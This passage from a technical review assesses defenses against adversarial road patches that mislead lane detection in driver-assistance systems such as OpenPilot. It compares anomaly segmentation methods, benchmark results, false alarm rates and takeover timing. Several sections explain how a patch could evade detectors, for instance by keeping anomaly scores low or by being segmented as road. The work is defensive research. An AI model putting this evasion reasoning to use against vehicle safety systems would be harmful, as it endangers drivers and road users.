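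At 7 m, however, the 36 m patch fills 38% of OpenPilot's input. The median is still 1, but the range is 9, so ADAV detects nothing if λ is 1 or more. At 5 m, the patch fills 58% of the input and the median is 10, so no window can exceed the threshold for any λ. A z-score avoids this problem if its mean and standard deviation come from clean images recorded beforehand.

SAC's shape completion has a different problem with size. Its largest square on COCO is 125 pixels wide and covers 15,625 pixels, while the patch covers about 54,000 in the full camera frame. A perfect prediction of the patch would differ from even the largest square by about 2.5 times the square's area, so shape completion would find no match and treat the image as clean. For unknown shapes, SAC can also keep the predicted region, but it then loses the guarantee that the mask covers the whole patch.

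Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses located large patches more accurately than small ones, although the object detectors performed worse after the defense had acted. For lanes, this favors raising an alarm over removing the patch, because a mask that left bright paint visible to preserve the lane markings would also leave fake painted markings visible.

A detector for road patches would therefore need training images of large gray patches at many distances, along with ordinary repairs, stains and shadows as harmless examples. Even so, the results on unseen designs suggest that its accuracy could fall on patches that look different from those in its training images. Anomaly segmentation, which flags anything unlike normal road, needs no examples of patches and could avoid part of this problem.

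## Road anomaly segmentation as a patch detector

Road anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of objects that do not occur in a network's training data, such as lost cargo or an animal on the road. An ordinary segmentation network has to label such an object as one of its training classes. Most anomaly methods start from a network trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, compute an anomaly score for every pixel and flag the pixels whose score exceeds a threshold.

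The developers of these methods had solid objects in mind, whereas a road patch is flat and can look like asphalt, dirt or paint.

### Scores from class evidence

The simplest anomaly score is based on the maximum softmax probability. For each class k, the network gives a pixel a raw score f_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j), and the anomaly score is 1 − max p_k. This is the variation ratio V from the previous section, computed for each pixel instead of averaged over the image.

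ODIN modifies this score by dividing the logits by a constant, which makes the probabilities more even, and by shifting the input pixels slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for familiar content than for unfamiliar content.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they discard information. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 1, −5 and −6, although the evidence for every class is much weaker in the second case. The energy score keeps this information:

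E = −log Σ exp(f_k)

It is −8.0 for the first pixel and −1.0 for the second, and a higher energy indicates an anomaly.

Many methods also use outlier exposure, which trains the network on artificial anomalies, usually objects cut out of COCO photos and pasted into street scenes. The maximized entropy method trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes at each pixel of a pasted object. With 19 classes, the entropy of such a pixel approaches log 19, or 2.94. PEBAL trains the network to give pasted objects high energy.

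### Scores from reconstruction and from masks

Road inpainting erases one section of the road at a time and fills it in from the surroundings. A second network compares the result with the original image and marks differences that suggest an object. The method resembles the masking and inpainting in Demasked Smoothing, but it compares images instead of labels. If a patch is much larger than the erased section, the inpainting model fills the gap from the patch around it, so the result differs little from the original.

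Mask transformers, such as Mask2Former, divide an image into whole regions. They output about 100 masks, each with a probability for every class. A pixel's support for a class comes from the masks that cover it and their probabilities for that class. The "rejected by all" score (RbA), as Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, describe it, is

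A = 1 − Σ s_k

where s_k is the support for class k, scaled to a common range. A pixel with a support of 0.9 for road and none for any other class scores 0.1. A pixel that no mask claims scores close to 1. Unlike softmax probabilities, the values s_k don't have to add up to 1, so the network can reject every class at once.

### Measuring success on the benchmarks

Researchers usually report average precision (AP) and the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the method flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

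*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two sets of real photos and private labels. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images with 26 types of unfamiliar objects, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of obstacles, and scoring covers only the road area.

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 differ greatly in how much of the image is anomalous. Random scores would reach an AP of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. In a million pixels, RoadObstacle21 has about 1,200 obstacle pixels and 391,000 normal ones. At an FPR95 of 0.8%, a detector would therefore flag about 3,100 normal pixels along with 1,140 obstacle pixels, a precision of only 27%.

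The table combines results from Chan and colleagues with later results from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The methods use different underlying networks.

| Method | Basis of the score | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
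| Maximum softmax | Class probabilities | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| ODIN | Adjusted class probabilities | 33.1% | 71.7% | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Road inpainting | Comparison with a filled-in road | – | – | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| PEBAL | Energy, with outlier exposure | 49.1% | 40.8% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Maximized entropy | Entropy, with outlier exposure | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA | Support from masks | 90.9% | 11.6% | 91.8% | 0.5% |
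| VL-Anomaly | Masks and text descriptions | 95.1% | 3.5% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| LARAD | Masks and road layout | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

Among the methods Mu and colleagues list, MultiShiftSeg has the highest obstacle AP, at 95.3%. The choice of network probably matters as much as the scoring formula. He and colleagues list ODIN at 91.5% AP on RoadAnomaly21, far above the 33.1% in the original benchmark.

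Fishyscapes, an older benchmark, also has two parts. Lost and Found contains images of small real objects on the road, and Static contains images with objects pasted in. On Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 0.06%, and Mu and colleagues list another method, PixOOD, at 93.6% and 0.54%. LARAD reaches only 77.8% and 11.6%, which its developers attribute to its reliance on scene layout. LARAD leads on Static with an AP of 98.0%, but *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) criticizes the pasted objects because they stand out as clearly unnatural.

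Scores for whole objects are much lower than scores for pixels. On the obstacle images, Zheng, Guo and colleagues report a pixel AP of 98.3% for their method but an object-level F1 score of 69.6%, which penalizes both missed and falsely detected objects. In the original benchmark, maximized entropy produced 151 false regions in 327 obstacle images and missed 136 of 388 obstacles, even with a lenient rule for counting a match. At 20 frames a second, this false-detection rate would produce about nine false regions a second, although the benchmark is not a sample of ordinary driving.

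Speed is less of an obstacle for anomaly segmentation than for the masking defenses. LARAD takes 73 ms per image on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, so it could check every second frame. There are plans to adapt it to NVIDIA's Orin chip. RbA takes 183 ms on a data-center GPU, and the extended version by Zheng, Guo and colleagues takes up to 367 ms, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 11 m.

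### Gaps in the road mask

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, found that one mask of their Mask2Former network consistently covers the road. Their software draws a filled outline around this mask and treats any gap inside the outline as a possible anomaly.

The software then crops each gap out of the image and passes it to CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. The texts describe the 19 Cityscapes classes. If CLIP matches the crop to one of them with a confidence above 0.8, the software dismisses the gap. Otherwise, it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99. An optional set of broader texts, such as "an unexpected object on the road", helps CLIP recognize objects outside the 19 classes.

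On the Lost and Found validation images, the method reached an AP of 67.4%, or 75.0% with the broader texts, compared with 17.2% for Maskomaly, which it extends. FPR95 fell from 35.7% to 11.2%. Yan and Elger call the AP result the highest on these images, but they did not compare it with OoDDINO or PixOOD. On 30 obstacle images from SegmentMeIfYouCan, AP was 93.2% and FPR95 was 0.41%. The method requires no retraining, so it would be easy to add to an existing system.

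A road patch could evade detection at either stage. If Mask2Former labels the patch as road, there is no gap to examine. This is likely for a patch that looks like asphalt or a fake painted line, since Cityscapes labels lane markings as road. A patch that the network mislabels as sidewalk would leave a gap, but CLIP might match the crop to "road" or "sidewalk" and filter it out.

The method may also miss large patches if the outline follows the outer edge of the road mask, because a patch that reaches the roadside or the bottom of the image then leaves a notch instead of an enclosed gap. The 5.4 m wide Dirty Road Patch extends past the bottom of OpenPilot's input for most of the attack, so the method might find no candidate even if the network doesn't classify the patch as road.

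### Why better obstacle detection may not help

The obstacle benchmark's labeling rules conflict with patch detection. Chan and colleagues label all drivable surface as "not obstacle", including parts of the road that look different from the rest. They define an anomaly by what an object is, so a car in an unusual color does not count. Flagging a road patch would therefore be a false positive and lower a detector's score.

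Recent methods are designed to avoid such mistakes. He et al. train their network to match image regions to text descriptions of the known classes, which reduces false responses on road surfaces and vegetation. Mu et al. criticize earlier methods for relying on unfamiliar textures. However, sensitivity to unfamiliar texture is useful for finding patches. An older method that often reacts to strange asphalt could therefore detect more patches than the best current methods, but with more false alarms on ordinary repairs.

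LARAD's method of teaching a network about layout may still be useful. Its training data included more than 6,000 images made by moving familiar objects in Cityscapes scenes, such as those found beside the road, onto the road surface. Adding these images raised AP on the older RoadAnomaly image set from 92.1% to 94.1%. A developer could do the same with lane markings by placing realistic paint where it contradicts the course of the lane. The network would then learn to flag a marking because of its position, which matters when fake lines look real. It would also need many examples of arrows, merging lanes and construction zones, where unusual positions are legitimate.

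Two other defenses, *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) and *ODDR* (2023), look for outliers within a single image. They assume that a patch differs statistically from the rest of the image, even when it looks natural to people. ODDR divides the image into overlapping fragments and selects a fixed share of them, choosing those that random splits separate most easily from the others. It then simplifies the image where enough of the selected fragments form a cluster. The method targets image classification and object detection. As with ADAV, a large patch at close range is a problem, because its fragments are no longer rare and may be no easier to separate than fragments of clean road.

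### When the attacked network supplies the score

An anomaly segmenter can reuse the network that the car already runs, which saves computation but lets an attacker influence the anomaly score. To create a false lane line, a patch must make the segmentation network assign a high probability to "marking" at certain pixels, and a higher probability makes those pixels look more normal. If the probability is 0.98, an anomaly score defined as one minus the maximum softmax probability is only 0.02.

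Methods trained with outlier exposure still compute the anomaly score from the network's logits for the known classes, as *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (2024) explains. *PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly detection paper unrelated to the certified defense of that name, describes attacks that switch pixel scores from anomalous to normal or vice versa, and calls the robustness of anomaly localization underexplored.

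LARAD adds a separate branch for anomalies, but the branch searches only where an anomaly score based on maximum softmax exceeds 0.1. It therefore skips any patch that the network assigns to a known class with more than 90% confidence. When Mu and colleagues replaced the score with a uniform map, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 94.1% to 93.3%. Removing this weakness would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, although both versions still use features from the same underlying network.

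A separate network would be harder to mislead, since Shekhar and colleagues found that patches made for one segmentation network hardly affected others. But an unaffected network is also less likely to flag the patch. It would process a gray patch much like any other gray surface and would probably label it as road. The separate network helps only if the patch looks unfamiliar to it, and an attacker can try to prevent that.

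### Posters that look like road

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how a poster's resemblance to the road affects both an attack and a defense. The attack used a poster on the road to make a 3D object detector, which estimates the positions of vehicles and people around a car, report a vehicle that wasn't there. The posters looked like ordinary road surface, measured 2 by 4 m and lay 7 to 10 m from the car.

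Across six detectors, 37 to 63% of the road-style posters produced a false vehicle within 2 m of the poster's center. An earlier poster with a conspicuous pattern had a higher success rate, 83 to 93%. The researchers tried two separate defenses: retraining the detectors on images with posters, and training a small segmentation network to find the posters so that software could mask them. The table gives success rates for the detector BEVDet, except for the retraining figures, which are approximate and cover several detectors.

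| Poster | No defense | Detector retrained on posters | Posters segmented and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous pattern | 91.0% | under 2% | 19.7% |
| Road style | 62.6% | about 20% | 32.4% |

Segmentation removed 78% of the conspicuous poster's success but only 48% of the success of the road-style posters. These posters were less effective than the conspicuous one without the defense but more effective with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both the road-style posters' resemblance to the road and their variety, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the resemblance.

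The segmentation network was trained on examples of posters. A road anomaly segmenter would have to recognize them without such examples, so it could easily do worse. The experiment also measured only how often the attack still succeeded, not how often the segmentation network masked clean road.

Making the patch less conspicuous may weaken a lane attack less than an attack that creates a false vehicle. The Dirty Road Patch's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points at its least conspicuous setting, whereas the two posters differed by 28 points. The comparison is rough because the studies restricted the patterns in different ways, and a false vehicle requires different image content from a bent lane line.

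Printing errors could make a patch both less effective and easier to notice, so tests with digitally inserted patches may understate how well a detector would do on a real road. Wang and colleagues found that the road-style poster depended on accurate colors more than the conspicuous poster did. The printed road-style poster worked in 49% of the images taken in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors.

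### A direct test on road patches

No published study appears to have tested a road anomaly segmenter on patches that mislead lane detection. The closest experiment is in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), which generates a new street scene from the predicted labels and compares it with the camera image. If an attack has changed the labels, the two images should not match. The researchers tested this on attacked versions of 500 Cityscapes and 1,000 BDD100K images, but the attacks altered the whole image instead of adding a patch. Cityscapes labels also contain no lane markings, so the generated scene could not show where the network had placed a line.

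A direct test would need five kinds of road surface, all filmed from a moving car or inserted into such recordings:

- clean road without repairs or stains
- ordinary repairs and stains of about the same size as the patches
- harmless patches with the same outline and range of grays as the attack, but no effect on the lane lines
- patches that bend the lane lines, made without regard to the anomaly segmenter
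- patches that bend the lane lines and are designed to keep the anomaly score low

The researchers should set the threshold using only the clean road and the repairs, so that it gives a fixed false alarm rate. At 20 frames a second, one false alarm per hour is one in 72,000 frames, which is too rare to measure with a benchmark of a few hundred photos. Even three hours of driving without an alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per hour.

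Recall should count approaches to a patch, not pixels. An approach counts as detected if the alarm comes before the car leaves its lane, preferably early enough for the driver to react. Detecting 76 of the 80 scenarios in the Dirty Road Patch study would give a recall of 95%, but the true value could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%.

If the segmenter flags the harmless patches as often as the attack patches, it is reacting to unusual surfaces rather than to anything specific to an attack. It will then probably flag many road repairs too.

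Recall on patches designed to evade the segmenter is of little use unless the test also reports the lateral deviation those patches still cause. A patch that escapes detection but moves the car by 10 cm is much less dangerous than one that moves it by the 0.735 m needed to leave a highway lane. The test should also run each segmenter in two versions, one that shares its network with lane detection and one that doesn't, to measure how much protection a separate network adds.

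## False alarms from ordinary road surfaces

Many ordinary features of a road have properties that patch detectors look for. A fresh asphalt repair, for example, is a large dark gray area, much like the Dirty Road Patch. The likeliest causes of false alarms are:

- asphalt repairs, which are dark areas with straight edges, sometimes as wide as the lane
- sealed cracks, which are thin black lines of bitumen that can run along a lane for many meters
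- skid marks, which are dark curves that may lead out of the lane
- stains from oil or dirt
- old or "ghost" markings, where traces of removed paint still have the shape of a lane line
- shadows of fences, railings and wires, which lay dark and bright stripes across the road
- reflections on wet roads, which add bright streaks and can hide the real markings
- manhole covers, which differ from the asphalt in color and texture

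Some ordinary road surfaces bend the detected lane lines even though they are not attacks. A detector that never flagged ordinary surfaces would also miss some real steering errors.

### How common cracks and repairs are

The Federal Highway Administration's table *Federal-Aid Length* (2025) gives the amount of cracking on about 648,000 miles of US road in 2024. Cracking was below 5% on 69% of this length, in a middle band on 19%, and in the worst band on 12%. The worst band starts at 20% for asphalt and at 10 or 15% for concrete.

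The roads best suited to lane centering are in better condition than other roads. In FHWA's *National Highway System Length* (2025), 4% of rural Interstate mileage is in the worst condition band, compared with 10% for other rural roads in the National Highway System. Differences between states are larger. The worst band covers 32% of federal-aid mileage in Alabama but less than 2% in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, so a false alarm rate measured in Texas would poorly predict the rate in Alabama.

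These tables don't count repairs, but British figures suggest how common they are. Volk, in *National disgrace*, reports that local authorities in England and Wales filled 1.9 million potholes in 2025, or nine or ten per mile across roughly 200,000 miles of local road. The pothole count comes from a survey for the Asphalt Industry Alliance, which has an interest in more road spending. PBC Today's *The latest Annual Local Authority Road Maintenance (ALARM) survey* also reports 2.2 million road openings by utility companies in a year, each of which normally leaves a patched trench.

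A car that stored the locations of harmless repairs would also have to keep updating its list, because many repairs are temporary. According to Warwickshire County Council's *What we are doing about potholes and other road defects*, 4,643 of the 12,857 potholes repaired in 2025/26 received a temporary repair.

Minor roads are in the worst condition. According to The AA's *Road conditions in England to March 2025* (2026), a summary of official statistics, 5% of local authorities' A roads needed maintenance, compared with 7% of B and C roads and 17% of unclassified roads. These percentages are a weak guide to the number of repairs. The Department for Transport's *Road condition statistics a basic guide and quality assessment* explains that the condition score combines ruts, bumpiness, texture and cracking, and that the survey machines can't identify potholes.

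### Anomaly detection by road surface

Chan and colleagues broke down their obstacle benchmark by road surface. The table shows average precision for three of the methods they tested.

| Road surface | Images | Maximum softmax | Road inpainting | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray asphalt | 66 | 43.4% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Brick | 39 | 32.7% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
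| Motorway | 30 | 4.8% | 83.1% | 64.3% |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3% | 77.0% | 96.9% |
| Wet road with sun reflections | 72 | 2.1% | 29.4% | 43.2% |
| Cracked road surrounded by snow | 40 | 11.7% | 21.0% | 77.1% |

Road inpainting works very well on gray asphalt but poorly on cracked road, likely because the inpainting model cannot redraw a crack it has erased, so the real crack looks like an object. Maximized entropy does much better on cracks, but it also loses more than half of its score in sun reflections and reached only 41.0% on a separate set of night images.

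The rows differ in more than road surface. Each group of images comes from one kind of scene, with its own obstacles and distances, and average precision falls both when a method misses obstacles and when it flags clean road. However, Chan and colleagues name cracks and leaves as possible causes of false positives, and suggest that a method may mistake a whole gravel or wet surface for an anomaly.

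Average precision can also hide false alarms. It measures how well the scores separate obstacles from road within one group of images, regardless of how high the scores are overall. If every pixel of a gravel road scored above a threshold set on smooth asphalt, and the obstacles scored higher still, average precision would be excellent, but a car using that threshold would flag the whole road.

These results date from 2021. The best later method reaches about 95% across all surfaces combined. A third of the images show cracked road or sun reflections, so later methods have probably improved on those surfaces too.

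Ignoring small regions removes many false detections. When Chan and colleagues discarded flagged regions of fewer than 50 pixels, false detections with maximized entropy fell from 758 to 158, and missed obstacles stayed at 177. A detector for road patches could set a much higher minimum size, at least at close range. This would remove specks and short cracks but not a road repair as large as an adversarial patch.

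### Worn and rural roads as unfamiliar territory

A worn country road looks different from the city streets in Cityscapes, the usual training data for anomaly segmenters. This is a domain shift, a change in the overall look of the images rather than a new object in them.

Chan and colleagues tested obstacle detection methods on two datasets. The Lost and Found images come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes and show similar streets, while the newer benchmark includes gravel, snow and cracked asphalt. One method, embedding density, compares each pixel's internal features with those from Cityscapes. When set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, it flagged 10.4% of normal pixels on Lost and Found. On the newer benchmark it flagged 46.4% and produced about 34 false regions per image. For another method, maximized entropy, the share of normal pixels flagged fell from 9.7% on Lost and Found to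 0.8% on the newer benchmark. A domain shift therefore does not harm every method, and a low false alarm rate on city streets does not predict which methods will work well on a country road.

Gao, Yan and He (*ATTA*, 2023) found that detectors often fail to distinguish a domain shift from an unfamiliar object. When they added artificial smog to a street scene, the detector PEBAL gave high anomaly scores to ordinary pixels. Their remedy compares the statistics of the network's internal values on each new image with those from training. The more they differ, the more it adjusts the network's normalization to the new image. It then briefly retrains the network on that image. This improved the detectors they tested across several benchmarks, especially under severe shifts.

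Smog is only a rough stand-in for worn asphalt, and the remedy could make patches harder to detect. A large patch at close range would strongly affect the image's statistics, and the network might then adapt to it as if it were a new type of road.

### Natural patterns that mislead lane detectors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, measured how such artifacts affect lane detection itself. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, covers 14 types of natural pattern that resemble or hide lane markings, at five levels of severity. They built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator, trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on about 50,000 other images, with and without the patterns.

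The table gives the average loss over the seven detectors, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of lane points within the usual 20-pixel tolerance. The F1 score is based on whole lines, and a line is correct only if more than 85% of its points are within that tolerance.

| Category | Types | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
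| Traffic obstruction | Vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | Streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Railing shadows are particularly difficult because the bright strip between two of them can have the shape and color of a painted line. Over all categories, accuracy fell by 5.3 points and the F1 score by 10.5. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe.

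On average, cracks, repairs and tire marks moved few lane points by more than 20 pixels. However, the results are not broken down by type of road damage, and the 20-pixel tolerance is generous. At the full resolution of the simulated camera, 20 pixels equal 0.22 m at a distance of 7 m and 0.94 m at 30 m, so a tire mark could bend a distant detected line by half a meter without lowering the measured accuracy.

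The driving tests support this caution. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the simulator and counted a failure when the car strayed by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 s, the local-road criterion from the Dirty Road Patch study. Although road damage had caused the smallest loss of accuracy, the car met the failure criterion in 92% of frames on damaged roads. The paper gives no OpenPilot failure rate for the same roads without damage, so it is unclear how many of these failures the damage caused. In another case, tire marks led the car into a wall. A second driving system, LMDrive, failed in 11% of runs without illusions and 78% with them. The study also treats OpenPilot as a conventional lane detection system, which newer versions are not.

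In a physical test on a model road, a small robot steered by the lane detector LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The test shows that real shadows and surface textures can mislead a lane detector, but it is weak evidence of how a car would perform, because the robot moved at 0.2 m/s and chose among three steering commands twice a second.

All seven detectors were trained on simulated roads. LaneATT networks trained on real images did far worse on the benchmark than on their own test sets, with the F1 score falling from 97% to 48% for one highway dataset. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between simulated and real images small, mainly because networks trained on the simulator lost only 5 to 7 points on real images. The much larger loss in the other direction suggests that the exact percentages may not hold on real roads.

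For some of these errors, a better lane detector would help more than an alarm. Zhang and colleagues looked for image regions where a network's attention did not match the real lane lines, and pasted those regions into other training images. This raised accuracy under illusions by 4.2 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for other training methods.

### Which artifacts deserve an alarm

A warning is useful to the driver when the detected lane lines are wrong, whatever the cause. The table sorts the examples by appearance and by effect on the detected lane lines.

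| | Lane lines stay in place | Lane lines shift |
|---|---|---|
| Surface looks unusual | Most repairs, stains and manhole covers: no alarm | Dirty Road Patch, some tire marks: alarm |
| Surface looks ordinary | Clean road: no alarm | Railing shadows, ghost markings, neat fake lines: alarm |

An anomaly segmenter detects whether part of the road looks unusual, but a useful alarm has to detect whether that part changes the lane lines the car perceives. Whenever the segmenter flags a region, the car could detect the lane twice, once on the original image and once with that region masked, and raise an alarm only if the lines differed by more than a set tolerance. A stain that does not affect the lines would then cause no alarm, though each check would require one extra pass through the lane network.

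This check fails when the flagged region hides most of the lane, as the 36 m patch does. It also misses shadows and fake lines that the segmenter does not flag. The road-strip masks for certified detection do not depend on appearance, so a misleading shadow can trigger detection just as a patch can.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

At 20 images a second, a car processes 72,000 images an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.1% per image would be excellent on most benchmarks, but it means 72 false alarms an hour. The lane line verifier by Xu and colleagues flagged about 4% of real lines, which would produce about 2,880 false alarms an hour for a single line checked in every image. The 20% false alert ratio for certified segmentation counts pixels, so converting it to an alarm rate requires a developer to decide how many flagged pixels trigger an alarm.

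Requiring several flagged images in a row would probably help less than if errors were independent, because successive images show nearly the same road. Independent errors at a rate of 0.1% would occur twice in a row only once in 14 hours. At 65 mph, however, a repair takes 0.85 s to move from 30 m ahead to the bottom of OpenPilot's input, and it appears in 17 images in that time. If it triggers the detector in one image, it will probably do so in the next.

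A simple model can include this effect. Let N be the number of images per hour, p the share of images flagged by mistake, and c the probability that an image is flagged if the previous one was. The expected number of runs with at least k flagged images is then

N p (1 − c) c^(k−1) per hour

The table applies this to a rate of 0.1% and counts each run as one alarm. With c = 0.9, an average run lasts ten images.

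| Flagged images required | Added delay | Distance at 65 mph | Alarms per hour, independent errors | Alarms per hour, c = 0.5 | Alarms per hour, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 m | 72 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 0.05 s | 1.5 m | 0.07 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 s | 5.8 m | Almost 0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.45 s | 13 m | Almost 0 | 0.07 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.95 s | 28 m | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.0 |

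If errors are strongly correlated, requiring 20 flagged images in a row before a warning still leaves one false alarm an hour. The warning would also come too late, because the Dirty Road Patch needed only 18 images on average to push the car out of its lane. Requiring ten in a row takes about half of that time, and a single unflagged image restarts the count. A rule such as eight flagged images out of ten would tolerate some unflagged images but allow more false alarms.

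Counting road features, rather than images, gives a more direct estimate of how often a driver will get false alarms. A car driving at 40 mph on a road with nine repairs per mile passes 360 repairs an hour. If 1% of them trigger an alarm, the driver gets 3.6 false alarms an hour, however many images show each repair. For the driver to get only one false alarm in ten hours, the detector can flag no more than one repair in 3,600. A repair that triggers an alarm on one commute will also probably trigger another on the next.

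### How often an alarm would mean an attack

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are correct. If a car meets a patch a times per hour of driving, the detector catches a share r of them, and it also raises f false alarms per hour, then

P(attack | alarm) = a r / (a r + f)

The frequency of attacks has to be assumed. Suppose that a car meets a road patch once in a million hours of driving, or about once in 2,700 years at an hour a day, and that the detector catches 95% of patches. If the detector also raised one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 1.1 million would be due to an attack. True and false alarms would be equally common only if the detector raised about one false alarm in a million hours.

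Attacks on a particular road could be much more frequent than this average, since every car that passes a patch is exposed to it. Comparing alarms from many cars would not distinguish a patch from a harmless repair, because both trigger alarms in one car after another at the same place.

The calculation is very different for an alarm that means "the lane lines are wrong." The last column below assumes that some surface, natural or not, misleads the lane detector once in ten hours, and that the alarm again catches 95% of these cases. An alarm in that column is false only if the detected lane lines were correct.

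| False alarms | Share due to an attack (one per million hours) | Share with wrong lane lines (one case per ten hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 72 per hour | 1 in 76 million | 0.1% |
| 1 per hour | 1 in 1.1 million | 9% |
| 1 per 10 hours | 1 in 105,000 | 49% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,050 | 99% |

At one false alarm every ten hours, almost none of the alarms would be caused by an attack, but about half would correctly signal that the lane lines were wrong.

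## What the vehicle does when lane perception cannot be trusted

An alarm about part of the road only helps if the vehicle can act on it. The vehicle can abstain, meaning it withholds a lane estimate that it cannot certify or trust. It can then issue a takeover request, asking the driver to resume steering. Drivers often need more time to respond than they have during a patch attack, so the vehicle also needs a way to steer until they take over.

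### From flagged rows to one decision

Certificates and detectors usually produce a separate result for each pixel or image row. The vehicle can first combine the pixel results into one result per row, trusting a row if the lane line's position in it stays within a tolerance, say 5 cm, whatever the flagged pixels contain. A simple rule is then to abstain when fewer than m of the n rows are trusted.

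The table applies this rule to the earlier example of ten rows that show the road every 5 m from 5 to 50 m ahead. The software fits a straight line to the trusted rows only. The second column shows how far a patch could shift that line at the car if the missing rows are the nearest. The last two columns assume that each row lacks a certificate in 10% of clean images.

| Trusted rows required | Possible shift at the car | Clean images without an estimate, rows fail independently | Clean images without an estimate, rows fail together |
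|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13 m | 7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.16 m | 1.3% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.19 m | 0.16% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.015% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.34 m | 0.001% | 10% |

A threshold of four is too low for a narrow local lane, where the car has only 0.285 m to spare on each side. A higher threshold does little harm if certificates fail at random. But on a worn stretch of road, neighboring rows will probably fail together, and then the car loses its lane estimate at any of these thresholds.

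The nearest rows matter most. Requiring five trusted rows, including two of the three nearest, reduces the possible shift from 0.25 to 0.13 m, but it also makes the car easier to interrupt. The three nearest rows are 5 m apart, so any patch longer than 5 m will at some point cover at least two of them, and if it makes those rows untrusted, the car will abstain.

With an empirical detector, the threshold matters only for patches that the detector at least partly flags, because if it misses a patch completely, every row looks trusted.

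The rule should also have separate thresholds for abstaining and resuming. A car that abstains below five trusted rows and resumes at seven will switch back and forth less often than one that uses the same number for both.

### How early an alarm must come

The Dirty Road Patch pushed the car out of its lane in about 0.9 s on average, while Sato and colleagues assumed that a driver needs 2.5 s to react. An alarm therefore has to come at least 1.6 s before the patch takes effect.

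The next table converts this into distances from the near edge of the patch. It assumes that the patch takes effect 7 m ahead of the car, where the recorded drives began, and that the car leaves its lane 0.9 s later at either speed. It also gives the height of the 36 m patch in OpenPilot's network input at each distance.

| When the driver starts steering | Distance at 45 km/h | Patch height | Distance at 110 km/h | Patch height |
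|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s after the alarm, as the car leaves its lane | 27 m | 23 rows | 56 m | 8 rows |
| 2.5 s after the alarm, before the patch takes effect | 38 m | 14 rows | 83 m | 4 rows |
| 10 s after the alarm, before the patch takes effect | 132 m | 2 rows | 313 m | 0.4 rows |

The distances in the first row are too short in practice, because a driver who starts to steer at the lane edge cannot stop the car's sideways movement immediately. Waiting for several consecutive flagged images would increase every distance in the table.

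Many of the defenses cannot warn this early. The lane line verifier by Xu and colleagues and certified detection may react only once the patch has begun to bend the detected lines, which leaves the driver about 0.9 s. Only a check on the road surface, such as anomaly segmentation, could react sooner, but at 110 km/h it would have to detect a patch 4 to 8 pixel rows high without flagging ordinary road repairs.

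The 2.5 s figure assumes that the driver is watching the road. In hands-off driving, the driver also has to reach for the wheel. In eyes-off driving, the driver first has to look up and understand the situation. The 10 s row is a benchmark for eyes-off driving, based on the minimum time that United Nations rules allow before an eyes-off system starts to stop the car by itself. At 110 km/h, a 10 s warning would be due when the patch was less than half a pixel row high, so this camera could not detect the patch early enough to request a takeover in time.

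### Rules for supervised driving

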